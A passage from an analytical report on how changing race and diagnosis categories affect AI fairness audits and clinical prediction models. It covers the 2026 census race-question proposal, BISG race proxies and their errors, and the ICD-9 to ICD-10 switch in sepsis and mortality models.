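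The decision is convenient for fairness benchmarks made from ACS records because the categories will stay as they have been since 2020. But the race field will continue to count Iranian and Egyptian Americans as White. Researchers can partly work around this with the survey's ancestry question, though people may not identify by their ancestry. New federal collections are supposed to use the 2024 categories, so a developer who combines one of them with the ACS could find the same person under MENA in one file and under White in the other.

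### The proposal to drop race from the census

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed two regulations in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). One would leave non-citizens without a green card out of the counts that decide each state's number of seats in Congress. The other would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the census form. Every US census since 1790 has collected race in some form.

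The Bureau's main reason is constitutional. It holds that the census exists to apportion seats in the House of Representatives, and that this count should be "colorblind". On practical grounds, it argues that a shorter form could encourage more people to respond, and that existing government records reduce the need to ask (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The Bureau also says in the notice that demographic questions put respondents' privacy at risk (Schneider, 2026, *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered*).

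The apportionment argument is correct that dividing seats among states takes only a headcount, but it doesn't show that the census should serve no other purpose. Governments also use the results to draw voting districts and distribute trillions of dollars. The practical arguments are hard to reconcile with other decisions. Schneider points out that earlier in the summer the administration banned the privacy protections that the Bureau had adopted for the 2020 census. The same notice considers adding a question about legal status. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes that the Bureau's research shows a citizenship question is likely to make the count less accurate.

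Many objections concern civil rights law, which relies on race counts for small areas, but another is that the change would make other surveys less accurate. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (2026) publishes a letter from 26 senators, one of them a Republican. They quote a regulatory filing in which the Bureau concedes that the rule "deteriorates the accuracy" of statistics such as cancer, poverty and unemployment rates. Surveys reach only a sample of people, so statisticians weight the answers to match known population totals, which start from the census. The ACS could therefore keep asking about race but produce less reliable data on it. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses and warns of significant costs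 for the many industries that use market research.

The Bureau extended the comment period from 13 October to 2 November. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) puts the total at nearly 150,000 comments. Contreras cites an outside analysis of the 52,424 comments published by mid-October, which found that 86% opposed the proposal. This figure is a poor guide to public opinion because it covers only those who felt strongly enough to comment.

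As of early December 2026, the rule is still a proposal. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027. Lawsuits are likely, and a new president could reverse the plan after January 2029. The National Association of Counties' *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026) says that writing the new residence criteria into the Code of Federal Regulations would make them harder to change for later censuses. The ban on race questions would go into the same code, so reversing it might take some time.

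### Taking race from existing records

If the census stopped asking about race, the Bureau could still publish race counts by combining government and other records to assign race, as it already does when it works with administrative data. Contreras notes that the proposal doesn't specify whether this method would replace people's own answers in 2030, and that the Bureau hasn't explained how else it would produce detailed counts.

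The substitution would change what the race field measures. A census answer records how a person, or someone in their household, describes the person's race at the time of the count. A record from another file may be years old, may follow a different category scheme, and may contain a clerk's guess. Civil rights advocates object that the government would be deciding people's race for them. Some people's answers also change over the years, as Hudson and colleagues describe, and carrying old answers forward would hide those changes.

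Earlier census answers are probably the best source available, and the Bureau now uses them first when it replaces Some Other Race in its modified race file. But children born after April 2020 and people who have moved to the country since then have never been in a census. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, notes that the proposal would also draw on tax records, but federal tax returns don't ask about race. For people with no usable record, the Bureau would need a statistical model, as it did for part of the modified file.

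Old records preserve old definitions, and few have a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category. The 2020 census could help because people could write "Lebanese" or "Egyptian" on the line under White, and the Census Bureau could recode those answers as MENA. It couldn't do so for people who ticked White and wrote nothing.

A race field is most awkward for an auditor when it contains a model's predictions. A model that predicts race from a person's household and neighbourhood will tend to be wrong about people who don't resemble their neighbours. If the system under audit treats these people differently from those who do, the audit will assign some of the system's errors to the wrong racial group. Collecting more records of the same kind will not fix this.

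### Race labels in AI datasets

The federal standard doesn't bind private dataset makers, and their categories differ from it and from each other. One of the most heavily used fairness datasets comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its two-year follow-up file covers 7,214 people: 3,696 African-American, 2,454 Caucasian, 637 Hispanic, 377 Other, 32 Asian and 18 Native American.

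The race labels in COMPAS came from the county sheriff's office, which gave each person only one. Hispanic defendants therefore have no separate race recorded, whereas Hispanic respondents in the ACS have an ethnicity and usually a race. This means "Caucasian" in COMPAS and "White alone" in the ACS cover different populations, regardless of who chose the label. A researcher who tests the same fairness method on both datasets is comparing results for differently defined groups.

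Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that researchers too often treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, even though institutions produce the categories and a person's race has several dimensions, such as how they identify and how others see them. The sheriff's labels can still be useful. If the question is whether officials treat people differently because of how they look, an official's impression may be a better measure than the person's own answer. Some commenters on the 2024 standard made the same point about race recorded by observation. Problems arise when a study uses observed race to answer a question about self-reported race, or the reverse.

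Face datasets go further, because their labels often come from strangers looking at photographs. FairFace, a collection of 108,501 images, has seven groups, including Middle Eastern and Latino, which crowd workers assigned. Racial Faces in the Wild, a test set for face recognition, has four: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Two hypothetical people show how far the schemes diverge:

| Category scheme | An Iranian American man | A Mexican American woman who identifies with none of the listed races |
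| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 standard, as in the ACS | White | Hispanic, and Some Other Race |
| 2024 standard | Middle Eastern or North African | Hispanic or Latino |
| COMPAS records | Probably Caucasian or Other | Probably Hispanic |
| FairFace | Middle Eastern, if the labellers think so | Latino, if the labellers think so |
| Racial Faces in the Wild | No category of his own | No category of her own |

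Categories with the same name can also differ between datasets. A classifier learns who counts as, say, Asian or White from the labels in its training data. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained separate classifiers on four face datasets with nominally equivalent racial categories and measured how well the classifiers agreed about the same faces. They found that each dataset encoded a substantially different racial system, and that some categories were consistently less stable than others. They also found signs that the labels followed stereotypes, so that ethnic groups whose members didn't fit the stereotype tended to fall outside the category. If an audit uses such a classifier to supply race labels, a different training set could produce different groups from the same photographs.

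*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers published between 2018 and 2020 at the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness. The papers defined race in different ways, sometimes within a single analysis. Few described how they chose their categories, and even fewer justified the choice.

Those papers are at least six years old, and the practice may have improved. The underlying data have changed less. Zhang and Chu's 2026 audit uses ACS records from 2018, and the hospitals that Tsalidis and colleagues described in 2025 still submitted incompatible race lists to a shared database.

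### What finer categories reveal and cost

Requiring detailed answers can reveal large differences that broad groups hide, such as those Movva and colleagues found when they compared risk scores among Asian patients in Boston. But it also makes the samples smaller. Only about 6,000 of those Asian patients had a narrower code, an average of 1,500 for each of the four named groups. For a group of that size, a false positive rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a moderate gap. Missed cases are harder to measure. If 2% of the group have the outcome, there are only 30 cases, and an estimate that the score catches 80% of them has a margin of error of about 14 points. The COMPAS file has only 18 Native American defendants, so a measured error rate of 30% could easily reflect a true rate of 10% or 50%.

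Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 26 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference is about 74%, even if the model treats all the groups alike. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the auditor will then miss more of the real gaps in small groups, which were the reason for collecting detailed data. Small groups also raise a privacy risk, because someone may recognise individuals in a table that covers only a few people. The Office of Management and Budget allows exemptions from the detailed categories partly for this reason.

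Detailed answers are easier to merge later than broad ones are to split, which is a good argument for the 2024 rule that every detailed category must fit inside one of the seven main ones. Existing data fits these categories less neatly. For example, Movva and colleagues counted Boston's Brazilian patients as White, but the 2024 definition of Hispanic or Latino includes people of "other Central or South American" origin, which could cover Brazilians if read literally.

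## Fairness audits that infer race from census tables

The datasets described so far have a race field, but US lenders outside the mortgage market usually have no race data, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations generally forbid them to ask applicants about race. The Act also forbids them to discriminate by race, so a regulator checking a car lender's decisions needs information that the lender could not legally collect. Mortgages are the main exception, since another law requires mortgage lenders to record and report applicants' race. Insurers often lack race data too, and some state regulators now envision insurers estimating it when they test their models.

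When people's race isn't recorded, auditors usually estimate it from surname and address. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the 2000s, combines two census tables to give each person a probability of belonging to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lenders, adopted it for fair-lending work, and *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) uses it to measure bias in algorithms. Because the probabilities come from census tables, a change in how the Census Bureau codes race can change a lender's audit results even if the lender never recorded anyone's race.

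### The formula

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) gives the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

P(r | s, g) = p(r | s) × q(g | r) ÷ [sum over all groups r′ of p(r′ | s) × q(g | r′)]

- p(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r. It comes from a national census table of surnames that at least 100 people hold.
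- q(g | r) is the share of the country's members of group r who live in area g. It comes from census counts of adults by neighbourhood, or by ZIP code if the address is imprecise.
- The sum in the denominator makes a person's probabilities add up to 1.

There are six groups. Hispanic people of any race form one, and the other five divide everyone else into White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. The CFPB illustrates the calculation with a person named Smith, using the whole of California as the area to keep it simple:

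| Group | Share of Smiths in the group | Share of the group living in California | Probability for a Smith in California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 5.37% |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 16.61% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.83% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 3.54% |

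The method assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This is doubtful for a group as broad as "Asian", since Vietnamese and Indian Americans have different surnames and tend to live in different places. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) relaxes the assumption by adding counts of surnames by place from voter registration lists.

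The CFPB tested its version of BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. The AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Hispanic, White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, but only 0.68 for Native American and multiracial applicants. Of the 741 people who reported more than one race, the method gave 682 less than a 10% probability of being multiracial. BISG can therefore barely detect multiracial people, the group that the 2020 census rule enlarged most.

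Inferring race is also less reliable for people with rare surnames. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, matched voters in North Carolina and Florida to the newest surname table. They found no entry for 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters. The CFPB's 2014 method drops such people from the analysis, while other versions use the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai instead train a neural network to estimate race from the spelling of the name, which improves predictions for unlisted names.

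### Tables from different censuses

A surname table for 2020 does exist. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists 156,621 surnames and 53,615 first names. But it came out only in April 2026, more than two years after the CFPB had begun to use neighbourhood counts from the same census. The CFPB describes its successive versions in its public code repository:

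| Version | Surname table | Neighbourhood table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 paper | 2000 census | 2010 census, Summary File 1 |
| From April 2017 | 2010 census, plus 5,155 names found only in the 2000 table | 2010 census, Summary File 1 |
| From April 2024 | The same | 2020 census, Table P11 of the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File |

In the 2024 version, the surname shares follow the 2010 rule for coding race, and the neighbourhood shares follow the 2020 rule. The formula multiplies the two as though both rules defined "White" and "multiracial" the same way.

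The neighbourhood counts also include a category, Some Other Race, that the surname table lacks. To reconcile the two, the CFPB spreads each area's Some Other Race count over the six remaining groups by iterative proportional fitting, which repeatedly rescales a table's cells until its rows and columns add up to fixed totals. A simple proportional split illustrates the idea. If a neighbourhood has 700 White, 200 Black and 100 Hispanic adults, and another 20 in Some Other Race, then 14 of the 20 are assigned to White, 4 to Black and 2 to Hispanic.

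Because the formula already counts Hispanic people separately, few people should need reallocating. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Population Counts for 22 Detailed Some Other Race Groups*, the largest non-Hispanic groups in the Some Other Race category are Brazilians, Guyanese and Cabo Verdeans. Their reallocation depends on their neighbours' race, so if the 20 people in the example were Guyanese immigrants, 14 would count as White. The Census Bureau's modified race file uses better evidence, but it has no counts for areas smaller than a county.

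The redistribution also does nothing for the Guyanese New Yorker who ticked Black, because the 2020 census already counts him as multiracial.

### What the 2020 coding rule does to the formula

The second races that census coders added in 2020 affect the two terms of the formula differently.

The neighbourhood term, q(g | r), is a group's count in one area divided by its national count. If the multiracial count triples in every area, the national count also triples and the term stays the same. If the national count triples but growth is uneven, the term rises by two thirds in a neighbourhood where the count grows fivefold and falls by two thirds where the count doesn't change.

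The surname term, p(r | s), is the share of people with a given surname who are in a given racial category, so it triples even if the increase is the same everywhere. Suppose the multiracial share of Smiths rises from 1.63% to 4.89%, and all the additional people were previously coded as White. The probability that a Smith in California is multiracial then rises from 3.5% to 10.2%, even though the neighbourhood term hasn't changed. An auditor who combined the old surname table with the new neighbourhood counts would still get 3.5%. The CFPB's mixture of census years therefore leaves out the overall rise in the multiracial count, probably by accident, and includes only the differences between places.

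Software can undo this protection. Dasanaike and Imai write the formula with the neighbourhood's racial shares divided by the national shares, which gives the same answer if both come from one census. If the neighbourhood shares come from 2020 and the national shares from 2010, an even tripling of the multiracial share triples the multiracial term. If a program falls back on neighbourhood shares for people with unlisted surnames, their multiracial probability also triples.

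In practice, much of the 2020 recoding cancels out because BISG, like many fairness studies, puts all Hispanic people in one group. Three effects remain:

- Non-Hispanic people whom the coders gave a second race. The non-Hispanic multiracial share of the population rose from about 1.9% to 4.1%, though some of the growth is real.
- Differences between places. The new method may have reduced the Black count more in New York City than in the country as a whole. If so, the neighbourhood term for "Black" would fall in parts of the city.
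- People who ticked "not Hispanic" but wrote an origin such as "Mexican", whom the Bureau moved into the Hispanic category.

Even with the 2020 surname table, the two halves of the formula may follow different rules. In Dasanaike and Imai's figures, 3.3% of the people in that table are multiracial, compared with 4.1% of the population. Surnames missing from the table could explain the difference only if about 11% of the people who have them were multiracial, which seems high. The table's shares also add up to 100% without a Some Other Race category, so the Bureau has apparently moved those people to other categories. If it also dropped Some Other Race as a second race, as it does in its modified race file, the Guyanese New Yorker would be counted as Black in the surname table and multiracial in the neighbourhood table.

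### How wrong guesses distort a measured gap

Even with perfectly matched tables, BISG will put some people in the wrong group. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) work out how these errors affect regression, the statistical method auditors commonly use to compare groups.

Let β_k be the true average outcome, such as an insurance premium, for people in group k. Each person's outcome is their group's average plus a personal deviation. If the regression contains only indicators for the groups, its estimate for group j is the average outcome of everyone whom the proxy labels j. Some of those people really belong to other groups. Write n(k→j) for the number who belong to k and have the label j. If the personal deviations average out to zero among the people with each label, what remains is

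estimated average for j = [sum over all groups k of n(k→j) × β_k] ÷ (number of people labelled j)

This is the same weighted average as for a recoded group, except that BISG does the recoding instead of a statistical agency. Xin and colleagues also prove that if labelling errors move equal numbers of people in each direction between every pair of groups, the estimated averages cannot be more spread out than the true ones. A large majority group tends to pull the other groups' estimates towards its own average.

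They test this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who report their race when they register. They assign each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender, assuming a standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord. They infer race with BIFSG, a version of BISG that adds first names, and give each voter the most probable label. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black. But the method labelled only 65% of Black voters correctly and labelled 32% of Black voters as White.

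The monthly gaps relative to White drivers, in dollars, were:

| Group | Self-reported race | Predicted from the mixture formula | Inferred race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

In the Black row, White people make up 22% of those labelled Black, which lowers that group's average to $2.08 above the true White average. Other groups make up 14% of those labelled White, which raises that group's average to $0.37 above the true White average. The gap between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71.

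An auditor using inferred race would have measured a gap of $3.42, twice the prediction and well above the true gap. The formula fails here because mislabelled people are not typical of their groups. BIFSG uses neighbourhood, so it tends to recognise Black people who live in mostly Black areas and label Black people in White areas as White. Premiums also vary by area. In the study, labelling errors increased in ZIP codes whose racial make-up is far from the state average, and the remaining errors were correlated with the part of the premium that race does not explain. Controlling for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the Black gap to $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with inferred race, so using inferred race still overstated the gap.

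These premiums differ only by ZIP code, age and gender, which maximizes the effect of errors related to place. Real prices also depend on each customer's driving record and credit, so the distortion in an insurer's own data could be smaller. The test still shows that an auditor can't assume the proxy's errors will be conservative.

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, reach a similar conclusion with individual records. They use 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic scheme for small businesses, whose borrowers had reported their race. The outcome is whether the loan came from a financial technology company rather than a bank or other lender. The table ranks seven methods, with 1 the best, on how well they classify individuals and how closely they reproduce three of the racial gaps:

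| Method | Classifying individuals | Black–White gap | Hispanic–White gap | Asian–White gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surname only | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| ZIP code only | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| BISG | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| BIFSG | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Zest Race Predictor, trained on voter files | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| NamePrism, built to infer nationality from names | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| BIRDiE, a correction to the gap itself | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |

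BIFSG classified individuals most accurately but gave the least accurate estimate of the Hispanic–White gap, overstating it by more than 40%. NamePrism understated the same gap by about 30%. BIFSG also reversed the direction of the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers, and BISG, BIFSG and Zest all reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers. An auditor who chose the most accurate classifier, as researchers often do, could therefore have identified the wrong group as having less access to these lenders.

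One weakness of the data is that the addresses belong to businesses, while BISG is designed for home addresses. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite earlier work in which business and home addresses gave similar results. They also contrast their reversals with a study of ride-hailing data in which inferred race reliably showed the correct direction of the gaps. Reversals are evidently possible, but nobody knows how common they are.

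### The case for using proxies anyway

The main defence of proxies is that many audits would be impossible without them. Without an estimate of race, a regulator could not compare the interest rates that Black and White borrowers pay on car loans. The CFPB relied on the method in a series of car-lending cases that began in 2013 with Ally Bank, which had to pay $80 million. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science". The CFPB said in its 2014 paper that the proxy analysis was only one factor in its reviews.

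This is a good reason to use proxies to find lenders that deserve a closer look, but a weaker one to rely on them for the size of a disparity or the compensation due, because the estimates in North Carolina and in the loan programme were far off. Proxies are also not always necessary. Researchers have obtained people's self-reported race by linking credit scores to mortgage records and bank records to voter files. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold race data and run the tests without showing the data to the insurer. Both approaches require access and legal permission that many auditors lack.

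Auditors often count anyone whose probability of belonging to a group is above 80% as a member and everyone else as a non-member. In the CFPB's mortgage test, this rule produced a count of 8,314 Hispanic applicants, when 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. A simple improvement is to add up the probabilities instead, which gave 11,516. But better head counts don't guarantee better estimates of gaps between groups, because using probabilities as weights causes its own bias.

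In a hypothetical neighbourhood, a lender refuses 40% of Black applicants and 20% of White ones. Of the applicants with surname A, 80% are Black, so the lender refuses 36% of them. Of those with surname B, 20% are Black, so it refuses 24%. The auditor sees only the surnames and the refusals. If the two surnames are equally common, weighting each applicant by the probability of being Black gives a Black refusal rate of 33.6%, and the same method gives a White rate of 26.4%. The estimated gap is 7.2 points instead of 20 because the method splits every refusal between the two races.

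McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, propose a correction called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). Its key assumption is that surname has no relation to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. In the example, this means that Black applicants face the same refusal rate whether they are called A or B. The auditor then has two equations:

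0.8 × Black rate + 0.2 × White rate = 36%

0.2 × Black rate + 0.8 × White rate = 24%

The only solution is 40% and 20%. BIRDiE solves this kind of problem statistically, using thousands of surnames. Among North Carolina voters, the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White people was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5.

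The assumption fails if surnames carry information about the outcome that race and place do not capture. A lender that discriminates by name would violate it directly. Country of origin is a more common problem. McCartan and colleagues note that an Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than Asian Americans in general. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez think this explains why BIRDiE came closest on the Black–White gap but did worse on gaps involving Asian borrowers. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) makes a similar assumption in a simpler regression. On mortgage data for Los Angeles, its method cut the error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

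An auditor who doesn't trust such assumptions can report bounds, the full range of gaps consistent with the data. Xin and colleagues describe work by Kallus and colleagues, who show that proxies alone generally cannot determine a single value for a disparity and calculate the tightest possible range. If half of 100 applicants are Black and the lender refuses 30 of the 100, anywhere from none to all of those refused could be Black, so the Black refusal rate could be anything from 0% to 60%. If 95 of the 100 are Black, at least 25 of the 30 must be, and the range shrinks to between 26% and 32%. Bounds are most useful where surname and address nearly determine a person's race, and may be too wide elsewhere to show whether a gap exists.

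### Wrong guesses and changed definitions

Each of these studies treats people's answers on one form as the truth and measures how often the proxy gets them wrong, or how much harm its errors do. A change in definition alters what the proxy is meant to predict. With 2020 neighbourhood counts, BISG may give the Guyanese New Yorker a lower probability of being Black than it would with 2010 counts. The lower probability is an error if the audit concerns people who call themselves Black, but not if it concerns people whom the Census Bureau codes as Black alone.

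The repairs don't remove this ambiguity. BIRDiE assumes that the census tables accurately describe race in the population, and bounds calculated from the same tables use the same categories. Either method could give a sound answer about groups the auditor did not intend to compare.

No published study appears to have measured how much the 2020 coding rule changes a BISG audit. The CFPB's repository still contains the 2010 files alongside the 2020 ones, so a lender could run the same customers through both and compare the gaps. But any difference would also reflect ten years of births, deaths and moves, and the noise that the Census Bureau added to the 2020 tables for privacy. Updating the surname table would add another change, because the Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026) reports that it also revised its method for compiling surnames.

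An auditor could test part of the rule more cleanly by calculating the neighbourhood term from both the ordinary 2020 counts and the Bureau's modified race file, using counties as the areas, to see how much the measured gap changes. The two sources describe the same population in the same year and differ mainly in how they treat Some Other Race. The test would miss people who ticked White and wrote "Cherokee" or "South African", since both versions count them as multiracial.

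## The move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 and models that use diagnosis codes as inputs

Diagnosis codes are more often inputs to a model than race categories are, so a new code list can change the model's predictions. Changes to race categories mostly alter the groups that auditors compare. In October 2015, US hospitals and doctors switched from the ninth revision of the ICD to the tenth for recording diagnoses. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 13,000 to about 68,000, according to *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*.

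The switch happened almost at once. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people and found that 99.8% of diagnoses from October 2015 already used the new codes. Death records had used ICD-10 since 1999, according to the CDC guide *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition*. For 16 years, therefore, a patient's hospital diagnoses and cause of death were coded under different revisions of the ICD.

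### Translating the codes

A simple prediction model has one input for each diagnosis code, which is 1 if the patient has the code and 0 otherwise. Obstruction of the bile duct is coded as 576.2 in ICD-9 and K83.1 in ICD-10. A model trained before the switch has an input for 576.2 but none for K83.1, so unless somebody translates the codes, it will process every new patient with a blocked bile duct as if they did not have the condition.

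The official crosswalk is the General Equivalence Mappings. CDC and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, spent three years developing it. CMS's *General Equivalence Mappings* compares the files to a pair of bilingual dictionaries. One translates ICD-9 into ICD-10 and another does the reverse, and they are not mirror images, because each lists the reasonable translations of the code that the user looks up. HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, from the US health department, gives these examples:

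| ICD-9 code | Meaning | ICD-10 translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 576.2 | Obstruction of bile duct | K83.1, with the same meaning |
| 942.33 | Third-degree burn of the abdominal wall | T21.32XA (burn) or T21.72XA (corrosion, meaning a chemical burn) |
| 851.42 | Bruising of the cerebellum or brain stem, with less than an hour's unconsciousness | Four codes, which separate the cerebellum from the brain stem, and up to 30 minutes' unconsciousness from 31 to 59 |
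| 902.41 | Injury to renal artery | S35.403A, unspecified injury of an unspecified renal artery |
| V64.41 | Keyhole operation converted to open surgery | None |

An old record coded 851.42 doesn't specify which part of the brain was injured or how many minutes the patient was unconscious, so no crosswalk can choose among the four new codes. Converting ICD-10 codes back to ICD-9 is easier. For example, the separate ICD-10 codes for a torn right and a torn left renal artery both translate to 902.41. A hospital can therefore often keep an old model running by converting new codes back to ICD-9, although this loses some detail. If someone instead converts old records forward to train a new model, the side of a renal artery injury will be "unspecified" through September 2015 and will start to appear as right or left after that.

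Pregnancy codes are harder to translate in both directions because the two revisions classify the same conditions by different facts. For placenta praevia, a low-lying placenta, the ICD-9 code depends on whether the woman gave birth during that episode of care, and the ICD-10 code depends on the trimester. HHS says the two facts are uncorrelated, so the mappings link the codes by a fixed rule. For example, an ICD-9 code for a complication before birth maps to the ICD-10 codes for all three trimesters.

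Estimates of how many ICD-9 codes translate cleanly to ICD-10 vary widely. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* found a single ICD-10 translation for 10,741 of the ICD-9 codes in the Boston hospital data and several translations for 5,297. Ellis and colleagues cite a figure of only 5% for codes that map one to one. The two sources probably differ in how strictly they count, since an ICD-9 code's only listed translation may be approximate or shared with other ICD-9 codes.

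### The sepsis experiment

In 2022, researchers at MIT and a reporter at the news outlet STAT tested how models perform when diagnosis codes change and nobody translates them. Their paper, *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues), used the MIMIC-IV records of about 50,000 intensive care patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each model received up to 24 hours of a patient's data and predicted whether sepsis would begin six hours later. The paper defined sepsis by a worsening organ-failure score around the time doctors ordered both antibiotics and cultures. Because that definition doesn't use diagnosis codes, the switch to ICD-10 could affect only the models' inputs.

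They copied the published input lists of two commercial products. The list from Dascena, a company that makes prediction software, has six vital signs and the patient's age. The one from Epic has more than 40 items, including laboratory results, drugs and nine diagnoses that the researchers took from ICD codes, such as diabetes, hypertension and heart failure. For each list they trained a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score, and a recurrent neural network, which processes the hourly measurements in sequence. The training data came from 2008 to 2010, and the test data came from other patients in those years and from three later periods. They then removed the nine diagnoses from the Epic list and trained the models again. The table gives the AUC, averaged over three runs:

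| Inputs | Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic list | Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic list without diagnosis codes | Neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic list | Logistic | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic list without diagnosis codes | Logistic | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena list | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
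| Dascena list | Logistic | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network ended up barely better than chance when its inputs included diagnosis codes, but its AUC fell by only 0.045 without them. The timing is also consistent with the switch to ICD-10 being the cause, because the network was stable until 2013 and its AUC fell sharply in the period that includes the switch. The logistic model used the same nine diagnosis-code inputs, but its AUC fell by about 0.08 with or without them, so the change in codes made almost no difference to it.

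Yang and colleagues don't test why. One possible reason is that a logistic model gives each diagnosis a fixed weight, so losing the diagnoses doesn't change what the other inputs contribute. Their neural network first passed the diagnoses through several layers together with age, sex and ethnicity. If all nine diagnoses are missing, even for old and very sick patients, the network receives combinations of inputs that were rare in its training data, and the other inputs may then distort its prediction too.

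The usual way of testing a model would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers mixed patients from all years and split them at random into training and test sets, the neural network with diagnosis codes scored 0.787, the best result in the experiment. Without the codes, the neural network scored 0.783, but the logistic model fell from 0.724 to 0.669. The researchers' conclusion that the codes added nothing to overall accuracy in these mixed-year tests therefore holds for the neural network but not for the logistic model. Leaving out diagnosis codes could make some models less accurate.

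The rest of the decline has other causes. Over the decade, the hospital took fewer cultures early in a patient's stay. The definition of sepsis depends on when doctors order cultures, so the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12.

These models imitated Epic's and Dascena's products, whose code is private. The experiment also left out any retraining that a hospital might do. Most importantly, it did not try translating the codes. Both revisions include diabetes and hypertension, and a short list of ICD-10 equivalents for the nine diagnoses might have prevented much of the drop in performance. The neural network's fall to 0.525 is best read as the effect of an unnoticed switch.

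### Hospital deaths in the Boston records

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* combined ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes before training, but a difference remained. It used 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions, 2.9% of which ended in death, to predict in-hospital death. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses and procedures. The researchers grouped the thousands of codes into broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and merged the corresponding chapters of the two revisions. They then trained separate models on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on every year.

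The models mostly did best when the training and test years were both before or both after the switch. The study presents the scores as a heat map and gives no average for the drop, so it is better evidence that performance changed than of the size of the change.

To link the drop to the data, the researchers grouped the twelve years into two clusters by how similar their patient records were, and again by how similarly the models performed. The two groupings largely agreed, with P values of 0.02 or 0.03 in all but one comparison. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test treats the years as independent. Neighbouring years resemble each other for many reasons, so any two trends that turned at about the same time would tend to produce matching groupings, whatever caused them.

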